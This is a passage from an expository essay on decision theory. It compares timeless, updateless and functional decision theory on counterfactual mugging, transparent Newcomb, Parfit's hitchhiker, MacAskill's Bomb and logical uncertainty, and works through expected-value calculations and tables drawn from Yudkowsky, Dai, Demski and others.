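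The intervention changes the prediction here just as it does in Newcomb's problem. The difficulty arises before the intervention, when the agent conditions on tails and so assigns zero probability to heads, the only case in which the prediction affects her money.

If she had known about the game the day before, she would have paid a notary up to $4,950 for a contract binding her to pay on tails. Nesov suggests a contract under which she forfeits $1,000 to a third party if she keeps the $100. After tails, she would then lose $100 by paying and $1,000 by refusing, so she would pay. If she could instead rewrite her decision rule so that she pays on tails, she would do so for the same expected gain of $4,950. Timeless decision theory is therefore reflectively inconsistent on counterfactual mugging.

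According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential agents refuse to pay, while the timeless answer "seems undefined". Yudkowsky never formalized his procedure, but it is definite enough to show that a timeless agent also refuses. She conditions on everything she knows, including that the coin landed tails, and her decision has no influence on the coin. The wiki also reports his argument that someone who meets the problem repeatedly should pay, to improve her chance of $10,000 in the next round. That argument is sound, but it applies to a causal agent too. If there is one more round, paying is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $50 for each percentage point it adds to the chance that the predictor will expect her to pay, so an increase of more than two points would cover the $100. The argument doesn't apply to Nesov's agent, who has no further rounds.

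### When updating is harmless

Timeless agents also update in Newcomb's problem and in the gum case, but updating does them no harm there. We can see how the mugging differs by writing down the value of a whole policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to each observation the agent might make.

Let a world w be a complete list of the facts that do not depend on her policy, such as how coins land and whether the predictor makes an error. P(w) is the probability of w before she observes anything, and x(w) is what she observes in w. Her policy π prescribes the act π(x) when she observes x. U(w, π) is her utility in w if she follows π. Then:

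EU(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π), summed over all worlds w

Now suppose that her payoff in each world depends only on the act her policy prescribes for what she observes in that world. U(w, π) is then just U(w, π(x)), where x is her observation in w. For any world in which she observes x, P(w) equals P(x) × P(w given x), so the worlds can be grouped by observation:

EU(π) = Σ P(x) × [Σ P(w given x) × U(w, π(x))]

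The outer sum runs over observations, and the inner sum over the worlds in which she makes that observation. Each bracket contains only one act, π(x), so if she changes what her policy prescribes for one observation, the other brackets stay the same. She can therefore find the best policy by maximising each bracket separately, and the factor P(x) doesn't affect which act is best.

The bracket is also the expected utility she would calculate after updating on x. An agent who makes no plans and simply picks the best act after updating on what she observes will therefore do what the best policy prescribes. This is the normal case. For example, someone who checks the forecast before deciding whether to take an umbrella loses nothing by ignoring what she would have done under a different forecast.

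Newcomb's problem also satisfies the condition. The agent sees the same two boxes whether or not the predictor has made an error, so there is one observation and one act. Her payoff depends on that act through both the boxes she takes and the prediction, which the formula allows. Updating is harmless as long as she evaluates each act by intervening on the logical node, so that the prediction changes too.

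In counterfactual mugging the condition fails:

| World | Probability | What the agent observes | Payoff if her policy pays on tails | Payoff if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | 0.5 | A request for $100 | −$100 | $0 |
| Heads | 0.5 | No request | $10,000 | $0 |

The value of a policy is now:

EU(π) = 0.5 × U(tails, π(tails)) + 0.5 × U(heads, π(tails))

The second term is her payoff in the heads world, but it depends on what she would do on tails, so the sum can't be split into a separate choice for each observation. An agent who updates on tails keeps the first term and drops the second, although both depend on the act she is about to choose.

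If the predictor asks for c dollars, offers r dollars and uses a coin that lands tails with probability t, the best policy is to pay whenever (1 − t) × r is greater than t × c. But an agent who updates on seeing tails compares losing c dollars with losing nothing, so she refuses however large r is.

The same term takes the problem outside Yudkowsky's decision-determined class. On heads, the predictor decides whether to pay the agent based on what she would choose if it asked her for money, although it never asks. Counterfactual mugging therefore doesn't contradict his claim that a timeless agent does as well as Gloria on decision-determined problems, but it shows how much the claim depends on that restriction.

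The derivation also assumed that the agent's policy has no influence on what she observes. Some problems break this second assumption.

### A transparent box

Yudkowsky mentions one in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, his post of July 2009. It is a variant of Newcomb's problem from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, in which box B is transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in it only if it expects the agent to take box B alone whether she sees it full or empty. The predictor has an error rate of 1%. If an error means that box B is full when it should be empty, or the reverse, her four possible policies are worth:

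| If box B looks full | If box B looks empty | Chance that it is full | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take only B | 99% | $990,000 |
| Take only B | Take both | 1% | $10,990 |
| Take both | Take only B | 1% | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | 1% | $11,000 |

The best policy is to take only box B, whether it looks full or empty. One time in a hundred, the agent will have to take an empty box and leave $1,000 behind.

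Suppose a timeless agent sees that box B is full. To keep the graph small, let a single logical node determine whether she takes one box or two, whatever she sees. Arrows run from this node to the prediction, from the prediction to the contents of box B, and from the contents to what she sees, so her observation is a descendant of her decision node. Under the timeless procedure, she first conditions on everything she knows, including that the box is full. She then intervenes on the node and recomputes its descendants, which include the contents of the box and her observation of them.

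If she sees that the box is full and holds that observation fixed, she compares $1,000,000 for one box with $1,001,000 for both, and takes both. If the box were empty, she would compare $0 with $1,000 and again take both. The predictor foresees this, so she can expect only $11,000. She would therefore want to rewrite her rule before the predictor examined her.

If she recomputes the observation, setting the node to "both boxes" makes it 99% likely that box B is empty. She compares an expected $990,000 for taking only box B with $11,000 for taking both, and takes only box B. She gives up $1,000 even though she can see the million dollars and could take both.

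Yudkowsky gives no answer to the transparent problem in the post, but other things he wrote require recomputing. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* he lists Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems his theory solves. When the traveller decides whether to pay the driver, she can see that she is safely in the city, and her rescue is a descendant of her decision node. Suppose again that the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her. If she holds the rescue fixed, paying leaves her with $999,900 and refusing leaves her with $1,000,000, so she refuses. A driver who can foresee this leaves her in the desert. If she recomputes the rescue, refusing leaves her with nothing, so she pays. Arbital's analysis of the hitchhiker also recomputes the rescue.

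Yudkowsky's objection to causal decision theory supports the same conclusion. He faulted the causal agent Bob for imagining that one computation has two outputs. Suppose the predictor never errs and works by running the agent's computation. If the agent imagines taking both boxes and still finding box B full, she is imagining that the computation returned "one box" for the predictor and "both boxes" for her.

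Recomputing does not make her ignore the observation altogether, however. Suppose the graph has a separate node for whether the predictor made an error. This node is not a descendant of her decision, so what she learned about it from the full box survives the intervention. If she had thought herself equally likely to take one box or two, the chance of an error is still 1% after she sees the box, and she takes one. But suppose she had been 99% sure that she would take both. A full box then means either that she misjudged herself or that the predictor made an error, and these are equally likely. The sums become:

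EU(one box) = 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

EU(both boxes) = 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

She takes both boxes, as she expected. On this reading, a timeless agent can't be relied on to take one box if she starts out too sure that she will take two.

With that exception, the two readings give these results:

| | Transparent Newcomb problem | Parfit's hitchhiker | Counterfactual mugging |
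|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | Box B is full | She is in the city | The coin landed tails |
| Does her decision node influence it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Holding the observation fixed | Takes both boxes | Refuses to pay | Refuses to pay |
| Recomputing it | Takes one box | Pays | Refuses to pay |
| Best policy beforehand | Take one box | Pay | Pay |

Recomputing makes the agent follow the best policy in the first two problems but not in the mugging. The graph has no arrow from her decision to the coin, so the coin stays tails when she recomputes the node's descendants.

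### The rule she would adopt

Suppose a timeless agent can rewrite her decision rule on Monday, and she compares possible rules using the probabilities she has that day. She knows that a predictor will toss a coin on Tuesday and play Nesov's game with her, so a clause requiring her to pay if it lands tails adds $4,950 to a rule's expected value. Another predictor tossed its coin on Sunday. She saw it land tails and hasn't yet paid the $100, so a clause requiring her to pay that predictor subtracts $100.

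Always paying is therefore worth $4,850, while paying only Tuesday's predictor is worth $4,950. So she adopts a rule of paying only if she had not seen the coin by Monday. The two requests are otherwise alike, and Monday matters only because that was when she had the chance to rewrite herself.

The coin may also have landed on Sunday without her hearing the result. A causal agent would care whether the predictor had already made its prediction, because rewriting herself on Monday could not affect an earlier prediction. A timeless agent would treat her decision to rewrite herself as the output of a computation that a good predictor could have worked out on Sunday. She still gives tails a probability of one half, so paying is still worth $4,950 to her. The time of the toss doesn't matter to her as long as she hasn't learned the result by Monday.

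Adding the clause is not enough if she keeps judging rules by her latest probabilities. Suppose Tuesday's coin lands tails, and she can edit her rule again before paying. Deleting the clause would then save her $100, so she would delete it. The predictor would have foreseen this, so she would gain nothing from having added it on Monday. Her new rule must therefore use Monday's probabilities to judge later rewrites as well as acts. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed what is now called updateless decision theory, which needs no such rewrite.

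Whether rewriting is worthwhile also depends on which predictors she expects to meet. A reader of Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", a predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay in Nesov's game. No-mega does not toss a coin or offer a choice. Suppose the agent will meet one of the two predictors, and let p be the probability that it is No-mega. Then:

EU(pay on tails) = 4,950 × (1 − p)

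EU(refuse on tails) = 10,000 × p

Paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Nesov replied that the agent need only commit to paying in the exact situation he described, not to paying everyone who asks. But No-mega asks about that same situation. Another reader argued that once Nesov's predictor has appeared, No-mega is hardly worth considering. A third person objected that this argument relies on updating, which is incompatible with the case for paying.

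The third reader is right that the comparison has to use the probabilities from before anyone appeared. A timeless agent who thought No-mega sufficiently likely would have no reason to rewrite herself. But in the problem as Nesov states it, she expects only one predictor, so she still has a reason to do so. No-mega is also the less natural predictor. It pays people for what they would do in a situation they may never meet, much like the mind reader Yudkowsky and Soares use to show that someone could penalise any decision theory. In Nesov's game, the agent has an even chance of facing the choice.

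### What Yudkowsky conceded

Yudkowsky acknowledged the failure before he published his 2010 paper. In his version of the mugging, in *Problems I Can't Solve*, the predictor asks for $1,000 and would have given $1,000,000 if the coin had landed the other way, so a policy of paying is worth $499,500 on average. He calls paying the only reflectively consistent answer, because an agent who expected many such problems would rewrite herself to pay. But he admits he has no general theory that gives this answer.

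The difficulty, as he describes it, is that the agent seems to have to decide as if she did not know how the coin had landed, and then act on that decision even though she does know. He could explain informally why she should do this, but he could not write an algorithm that did it. A month later, in *Ingredients*, he wrote that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of his open problems with their updateless theory.

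The other problems on his list involve several agents. The economist Robin Hanson had given him one in which ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each, leaving nothing for the other four. Two of the six then offer the four outsiders an eighth each and propose to take a quarter each themselves. All six members of the new majority gain. But two of the agents with an eighth can now join the four who have nothing and propose a sixth each, and again everyone in the new majority gains.

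This can go on forever. In any division, the six agents with the smallest shares hold at most 60% of the pie between them, so they can vote themselves all of it and each take more. Game theorists call this an "empty core", meaning that for any division, some coalition could gain by overturning it. Hanson had used the example to argue that AIs living under a shared constitution with humans could not successfully conspire to change it, since any new agreement among them would be just as unstable. Yudkowsky did not want to rely on this and wanted a theory of what ideal agents would do in such a situation.

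The remaining problem concerns conditional cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a timeless agent defects against an opponent who will cooperate whatever she does. She wants to cooperate only with an opponent who will cooperate if she does and defect if she defects. He wants the same assurance about her, so his decision depends on how hers depends on his, which depends on how his depends on hers, and so on without end.

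Two agents in the same position who reason alike can avoid the regress. Each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion, and both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Yudkowsky did not know how to handle cases where many agents face different options and each wants to respond to how the others would respond. He says his theory works only where the agent can treat everyone else's decision as a function of her own choice alone. The description of Newcomb's problem specifies this function, and in the prisoner's dilemma it follows from the symmetry between the agents.

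The bargaining problems are weaker evidence against timeless decision theory than the mugging, where the theory gives a definite answer that the agent would have paid in advance to avoid. In the bargaining problems, the theory gives no answer, because the agent cannot yet tell how the others would respond to each of her options. Yudkowsky says his existing theory would handle the rest if someone could tell her those responses and what she could expect to receive.

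### Has she only learned something?

A defender of timeless decision theory can deny that refusing to pay is a mistake. The agent valued the policy of paying while the coin might still land heads, and she changed her mind when it landed tails, as people should when they learn relevant facts. Paying would cost her $100 and make nobody richer. Nesov himself asks whether giving up money for a purely counterfactual benefit can count as winning.

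The causal agent in Newcomb's problem could not use this defence, because she learned nothing about what was in box B between signing the notary's contract and wanting to escape it. In the mugging, the agent does learn something in between, which is how the coin landed. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* calls agents dynamically inconsistent if they prefer different commitments at different times without having learned anything new in between. By that definition, a timeless agent who refuses to pay after tails is not dynamically inconsistent.

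The two problems also differ in what an agent gains by acting as if she had already committed herself. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who takes one box without a contract usually finds the million there, so she gains as much as the contract would have given her. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who pays after tails gets nothing for her $100. If she refuses, she learns that she was not the kind of person who pays, but she loses nothing by it once the coin has landed tails.

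A reader of Nesov's post tried to make paying seem natural with a story about a lottery. Tickets cost $100, the prize is $10,000, and only two tickets are left, one of which must win. The sellers come to your house while you are out, and your neighbour Bob buys one for you. He picks the wrong one and asks you to repay him. Most people would probably feel that they should, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But other readers pointed out that you will go on living near Bob and want him to do such favours again. The story also doesn't say that Bob would have kept the prize if he had thought you would not repay him. If the story matched the predictor's offer in both respects, the sense of obligation would be much weaker. It weakens further at higher stakes, such as when the predictor asks for the agent's hand and would have saved her life on heads.

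One can also justify paying by denying that she has learned how the coin landed. If the predictor works by simulating her, then on heads it must simulate telling her that the coin landed tails. So when she hears "tails", she may be the real agent on tails or the simulated agent on heads. If these are equally likely and she cares about the real agent's money, paying is again worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950. This argument extends Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem, and it also assumes that a simulation would be conscious. It does not apply if the predictor makes its forecast without simulating her.

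The defence shows that refusing can be the best act given what the agent knows after the toss. But reflective consistency is a requirement on her decision rule, and before the toss she would still prefer a different one. A defender therefore has to give up reflective consistency as a general standard, or apply it only where the agent learns nothing between evaluating the rule and acting on it. The narrower standard is coherent and would still count against causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem, but adopting it means giving up the claim that a timeless agent never has reason to want a different rule.

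A symmetrical version of the mugging is a stronger objection to this position. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks the agent for $100, and gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent who pays in both cases is certain to gain $9,900, while one who refuses in both cases gets nothing. Since the payer gains in the actual world, her case for paying no longer depends on a purely counterfactual benefit.

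Suppose a timeless agent gives each request its own logical node. After she sees heads, let q be the probability that the predictor expects her to pay on tails. Paying is worth 10,000q − 100 and refusing is worth 10,000q, so she refuses. By the same reasoning, she would refuse on tails, and she ends up with nothing. She could avoid this by treating the two requests as the same computation, with a single node. But the predictor can make this harder to justify by asking for $100 on heads and $200 on tails. Someone who always pays still nets at least $9,800.

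An agent who keeps refusing to pay can argue that the prediction made for the other side of the coin does not depend on her current decision, so paying would only cost her money. Each step of this argument is correct on her graph. A causal agent reasons the same way in Newcomb's problem when she argues that the contents of box B do not depend on her choice.

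## Choosing a policy without updating: the updateless alternative

### Dai's proposal

After the coin lands tails, a timeless agent gives the heads world zero probability, so she refuses to pay. Wei Dai proposed a theory in which the heads world keeps its weight. He posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August 2009, almost five months after Nesov's puzzle, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish the timeless theory soon, so he combined ideas from the forum with some of his own. The name "updateless decision theory" (UDT) came later.

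Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program, S, that has to make a decision. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. Dai treats the universe as a larger program that runs S as a subroutine. What S returns on input X affects the universe wherever the larger program calls S with that input, and wherever it contains a logically equivalent program, such as a predictor's copy of S.

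S may not know which program its universe is, so it considers a list of candidates. It has a utility U for every way in which they could all run. It often cannot calculate exactly how its output would affect them, so Dai gives it a "mathematical intuition" that supplies probabilities, without explaining how this works. S then returns the Y that maximises:

Σ U(E) × P_Y(E), summed over all E

Here E describes how every candidate program runs, and P_Y(E) is the probability that the programs would run that way if S returned Y on input X.

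S uses X to identify which calls will receive its output, but not as evidence about which candidate is real. If a candidate never calls S with X and does not otherwise depend on S's output, S can ignore it because it doesn't affect which Y is best. S doesn't need to set that candidate's probability to zero and raise the probabilities of the others.

In the mugging, X is the request for $100. Heads and tails both keep their probability of one half, so if the predictor is reliable, S pays because:

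0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 > 0

If the predictor is less reliable, S pays as long as returning "pay" raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

An agent that never updates can still behave as if it had learned. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Someone draws them one at a time without putting them back, and before each draw S states a probability that the ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. S looks for the rule, from past draws to predictions, that has the best average score over all possible orders. In the orders that begin with a red ball, the second ball is red four times in nine. After one red ball, S should therefore state the p that maximises (4/9) log p + (5/9) log(1 − p), which is 4/9. An agent that updated on the first draw would also state 4/9. Updating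 is harmless here because what S predicts after a red ball doesn't affect its score after a white one.

The two approaches also differ over threats. In an example from the LessWrong article *Updateless Decision Theory*, Alice says she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Suppose the theft costs her $100 and revenge would cost another $500. Once Bob has stolen, a causal agent lets it go because revenge would only add to her losses. But if Bob steals from vengeful people 1% of the time and from forgiving people 50% of the time, vengeful people lose an average of 0.01 × $600 = $6 and forgiving people lose 0.5 × $100 = $50. An updateless Alice therefore takes revenge on the rare occasions when Bob steals. Game theorists usually exclude such plans by requiring each player's strategy to be the best one from every point in the game onwards, a requirement that updateless agents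 do not accept.

### From acts to policies

Dai's original rule, now called UDT1, considers one output at a time. He later found a problem that it handles badly. Someone copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing otherwise.

Copy 1 has to work out what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it concludes that copy 2 would also choose A, then by symmetry choosing B would imply that copy 2 chose B, so the copies can never win. If it concludes that copy 2 would choose B, then A and B both seem to win $10, and copy 1 may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

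Dai's revised theory, UDT1.1, has the agent choose a whole policy before she considers her input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over all E

M(f, E) is the probability, from the agent's mathematical intuition, that the candidate programs would run as E describes if she followed f. Using the probabilities she held before any observation, she finds the policy with the highest value and then does what it prescribes for the input she has received.

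In the two-copies problem there are four policies:

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |

Two policies tie for best, but both copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way. If they take the first winning policy on the list, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

UDT1 can also win if its mathematical intuition happens to treat the copies differently. For example, copy 1 might expect copy 2 to choose B whatever copy 1 does, while copy 2 expects copy 1 to choose A. But UDT1 itself does not supply these expectations.

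Dai suspected that timeless decision theory had the same fault, though he was not sure he understood the theory well enough to judge. He seems to have been right. If a timeless agent represents both copies' choices with one logical node, whose value is A or B, the copies always choose the same letter and lose. If she uses separate nodes, she assigns a probability to the other copy choosing A, then picks the letter it is less likely to pick. Copies that start with the same probability therefore pick the same letter and lose again. To win, she would need a node whose values are whole policies.

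Failing to coordinate can also leave an agent with a poor result that she has no reason to change. In another example from the LessWrong article, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and lets her choose $10 or $20. A simulation shows what she would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and she gets nothing if the two choices differ. Let q be her probability that her other self chooses $10. Under UDT1, choosing $10 is worth 10q and choosing $20 is worth 20(1 − q), so she chooses $10 if q is above 2/3. A UDT1.1 agent compares the policies directly and always gets $20.

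The best policy available to an agent may still be worse than one it could have prepared for. In *Cached correlated randomization*, two copies of Alice want to meet in one of two coffee shops while avoiding Bob, who hates her. If her policy sends both copies to a particular shop, Bob can work this out and go there. If each copy tosses its own coin, they may miss each other. Once separated, they cannot share a single coin toss. The paper proposes that Alice generate a long list of random numbers in advance, which both copies can then use.

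### Functional decision theory and the two choices

Yudkowsky and Soares list Yudkowsky's 2010 paper and Dai's 2009 post among the works that explored ideas like theirs. Their functional decision theory (FDT) keeps the timeless theory's central step, in which the agent supposes that her decision function has a different output and works out what would follow. But they claim that functional agents need no binding commitments because they can "simply adopt the optimal predisposition on the fly", which a timeless agent cannot do in the mugging.

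MacDermott and colleagues show what accounts for the difference. A mechanised causal graph gives each variable an extra parent, which fixes how that variable responds to its other parents. For the agent's decision D, this extra parent is her decision rule R. A predictor who knows her well responds to R, so R influences both her act and the prediction. If x is what she observes, the three theories maximise these expected utilities:

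EDT: E(U given D = d and x)

CDT: E(U given do(D = d) and x)

FDT: E(U given do(R = r))

The formula for functional decision theory does not include the observation x, so an agent that follows the theory is updateless. MacDermott and colleagues add that the agent in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper chooses only her rule's output for the present observation, not the whole rule. In this respect the published theory is closer to UDT1 than to UDT1.1, but the agent can choose a single output without updating on the observation.

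The formulas also differ in what an intervention on the agent changes. In a physical graph, changing the agent's rule affects only her own reasoning, so her twin in the prisoner's dilemma keeps his old rule. In a logical graph, the same change alters the output of her code wherever it runs, including in the twin. An agent therefore chooses separately which graph to use and whether to condition on what she observes.

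An updateless causal agent intervenes on her rule in a physical graph. She takes one box even when she can see that both boxes are full, because the predictor responds to her rule, but she defects against her twin. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a policy-based causal theory of this kind and argues that ignoring some observations is a virtue when an agent has to give reliable assurances. An agent who uses the logical graph but still updates cooperates with her twin and takes both full boxes.

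MacDermott and colleagues believe this last combination is new to the literature, although they think it resembles Spohn's theory. They do not discuss timeless decision theory, but it fits this combination if the agent holds her observation fixed. If she recomputes the observation, as Yudkowsky's treatment of the hitchhiker requires, she takes only one of the full boxes, and no cell of their classification quite fits that version of the theory.

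| Theory | How the agent evaluates an option | Does she update? | Against her twin | Full transparent box B | Mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act | Yes | Cooperates | Takes both boxes | Refuses |
| CDT | Intervenes on the physical act | Yes | Defects | Takes both boxes | Refuses |
| TDT | Intervenes on her computation's output | Yes | Cooperates | Takes both if she holds the observation fixed, usually one if she recomputes it | Refuses |
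| UDT | Works out a policy's logical consequences | No | Cooperates | Takes one box | Pays |
| FDT | Intervenes on her decision function's output | No | Cooperates | Takes one box | Pays |

The updateless and functional theories give the same answers in this table, but their authors think about logical consequences differently. The LessWrong article quotes Soares as saying that Dai does not endorse reasoning about impossible outputs with causal-style graphs. Dai hopes instead for a method based on conditioning, like the evidential theory, but using probabilities that include uncertainty about logic. Neither method has been fully developed. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to classify Dai's theory with the functional one, because both seem intended to capture the same kind of dependence.

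### A box with a bomb in it

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that an agent who ignores what she sees will sometimes do something absurd. In his example, Bomb, the agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but it contains a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent, predicted that she would take Right, and therefore put the bomb in Left. If the predictor had expected her to take Left, that box would be empty. The predictor has an error rate of one in a trillion trillion and left a note explaining all this. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict her choices again.

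Causal and evidential agents both take Right. According to MacAskill, a functional agent takes Left, because if her decision function returned "Left", it would also have done so in the simulation, and there would be no bomb. He objects that taking Left violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who knows for certain the outcome of each act should choose the act with the best outcome.

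The updateless answer depends on what the simulated agent saw, which MacAskill does not specify. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating any prediction as a prediction of the agent's rule, which requires saying what the agent is meant to respond to.

Suppose the simulated agent saw an empty Left box. She would have taken it, so a bomb can be there only if the predictor made an error. The best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb, so an updateless agent who sees a bomb takes Right, like everyone else.

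Now suppose the simulated agent also saw a bomb and the note. Let D be the cost of burning to death in dollars, and let the agent take Left whenever it is empty. Her two possible policies for seeing a bomb have these values:

EU(take Left) = −10⁻²⁴ × D

EU(take Right) = −(1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100

Taking Left is the better policy unless D is greater than about $10²⁶. If D is $10 billion, the risk costs far less than a cent. An updateless agent therefore takes Left even when she sees the bomb, and it kills her.

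A timeless agent who holds her observation fixed takes Right, since she compares certain death with losing $100. If she recomputes the observation, setting her decision node to "Left" changes the prediction and removes the bomb, unless the predictor made an error. She still keeps the evidence about errors that she got from seeing the bomb. If she had thought she was equally likely to take either box, the chance of an error is still 10⁻²⁴ and she takes Left. But if she had been virtually certain that she would take Left, seeing a bomb would be strong evidence of an error. With D at $10 billion, she takes Right if she had thought her chance of taking Right was below about 10⁻¹⁶.

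| | Simulated agent saw a bomb | Simulated agent saw an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Causal or evidential agent | Right | Right |
| Timeless agent, holding the observation fixed | Right | Right |
| Timeless agent, recomputing it | Left, unless virtually certain of it beforehand | Right |
| Updateless agent | Left | Right |

The timeless theory therefore escapes MacAskill's objection only on the reading that has the hitchhiker refuse to pay and die in the desert.

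*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* is one of several replies to MacAskill. Defenders point out that people with a policy of taking Left almost never see a bomb. If a trillion trillion of them faced the predictor, about one would die and the rest would each save $100. Judging the policy by that one death, they say, is like criticising someone for not buying a lottery ticket that happened to win. The comparison is weak because the agent can see the bomb before choosing, while nobody knows in advance which ticket will win.

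A better reply is that the example depends heavily on its numbers. A real agent would have some suspicion that the predictor was a fraud who put a bomb in everybody's Left box. With D at $10 billion, an updateless agent takes Right if her prior probability of such a fraud is above one in a hundred million. She would therefore need extraordinary confidence in the predictor to take Left. MacAskill can stipulate that she has it, but then readers should be wary of intuitions they formed about ordinary predictors and notes.

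Neal's 2026 argument about conscious simulations also extends to Bomb. If the simulated agent sees a bomb too, the agent cannot tell whether she is the simulation. Let r be her probability of being the real person. Choosing Left saves the real person $100 whether or not she is that person, but costs D if she is, so a causal agent chooses Left when r × D is less than $100. If she expects to choose Right, the real person almost certainly sees a bomb as well, so r is about one half and she chooses Right. If she expects to choose Left, the real person hardly ever sees a bomb, so r is tiny and she chooses Left. She makes whichever choice she expects to make, so the argument does not favour either box.

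It also assumes that a simulated agent would care about the real one. Someone who cared only about herself, whichever of the two she was, would choose Right, since she gains nothing by choosing Left if she is the simulation. Dai's theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utilities apply to complete histories of the universe, which record what happens to each copy but not which copy is "me". This may be acceptable when designing a program, but many people seem to be selfish in this way, and to follow the theory they would have to change their values as well as how they choose.

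Guaranteed Payoffs also has awkward results. Once Parfit's traveller reaches the city, she knows exactly what she would get by paying or refusing, so the principle requires her to refuse. Schwarz accepts the same kind of result in Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where he considers it rational to take both.

### Who receives the gain

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Abram Demski suggests that ignoring an observation can benefit an agent in two ways. In "all-upside" cases, she is better off in the situation she is actually in. In "mixed-upside" cases, only other possible versions of her gain, and she no longer believes that they exist. Whether ignoring the observation is worthwhile then depends on how likely she thought those versions were at the start.

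His example of an all-upside case is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. If she runs the simulation and treats the prediction as fixed, she takes both boxes. The predictor can work out that she will, so box B is empty. If she ignores what the simulation could tell her and takes one box, she receives the million herself. We can see that this is better without assuming anything about how likely the predictor was to fill the box.

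Counterfactual mugging is a mixed-upside case. The agent who pays after tails never receives anything, and her policy is good only if the probability of heads was above about 1%. In the symmetrical version, the predictor asks for money whichever way the coin lands. This is an all-upside case, since paying is the better policy whatever the coin's bias. A timeless agent who refuses after either result therefore misses a gain that she would have received herself.

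Someone could therefore design a theory that ignores observations only in all-upside cases. It would pay in the symmetrical mugging and refuse in Nesov's. Demski says such theories are possible and gives asymptotic decision theory as an example. He thinks an agent might need separate mechanisms, one that handles all-upside cases perfectly and another that offers a weaker guarantee in mixed ones. He later told a reader that he still used the distinction but had not yet got any significant results from it.

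Another reader objected that studying such theories is a waste of time, because an AI that refused to pay would soon replace its own decision rule. Demski replied that complete updatelessness may be impossible for an agent that is uncertain about mathematics, as a version of counterfactual mugging without a coin shows.

### Ignoring what one knows about mathematics

Suppose the predictor uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. It asks for $100 if the digit is even. If the digit is odd, it pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid had the digit been even. An agent who has not calculated the digit gives each possibility a probability of one half, so she would commit to paying. The predictor then shows her a proof that the digit is even and asks for the money.

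The difference between a coin that could have landed the other way and a digit that could not have been odd matters less than it seems to, because Nesov's coin is also deterministic. Someone who knew enough physics could have predicted the toss, just as someone with enough time could have calculated the digit. It is harder to decide what an updateless agent's original probabilities should include. If they include all mathematical truths, she gives an odd digit a probability of zero and refuses to pay. If they leave out mathematics altogether, she cannot work out what the predictor is doing or what $100 is worth to her.

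Demski uses the question of whether a large pseudorandom number is prime, which allows partial knowledge. Suppose the number has 100 digits, the predictor asks for $100 because it is not prime, and it would have paid $10,000 if it were. The value of a policy of paying then depends on how much arithmetic the agent does first:

| What she takes into account | Probability that the number is prime | Value of paying |
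|---|---|---|
| Its length | About 1 in 230 | −$56 |
| Also that it is odd | About 1 in 115 | −$12 |
| Also that 3 does not divide it | About 1 in 77 | $32 |
| A complete test | 0 | −$100 |

She should refuse if she stops after noticing that the number is odd, pay if she also tries dividing by 3, and refuse again if she completes the test. The updateless theory doesn't determine where she should stop. With an ordinary coin, she can use the probabilities from before the toss, but there was no time before the arithmetical fact was settled.

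A commenter on Demski's post tried to avoid choosing probabilities by having the agent search for proofs. The agent can find only short proofs, the predictor can find medium ones, and settling the mathematical question requires a long one. The agent tries to prove what each act would bring in both cases and picks the act with the highest total. She can prove that paying brings −$100 in one case and $10,000 in the other, a total of $9,900. She can't prove that refusing does better, so she pays.

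The commenter saw a serious problem with this result. The agent pays only because she cannot work out what would happen if she refused. She cannot prove that the question lacks an easy answer, and if it has one, the predictor will find it and might reward everybody. She could treat the digit like a coin only if she knew that the calculation was hard, which she is too weak to prove.

Demski replied that the agent could guess it from experience, as cryptographers do when they rely on a problem that nobody has solved. The agent might use logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as computation continues. The commenter then suggested that the agent spend a small, fixed amount of time choosing a successor program and let that program take over. That would handle the mugging, but Demski pointed out that after too little time the agent's probabilities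 could still be very bad, and so could the program it chose. If the agent waited too long, it would know the answer and choose a program that refused to pay. Demski called policy selection under this kind of uncertainty a messy compromise.

### What would settle whether to pay

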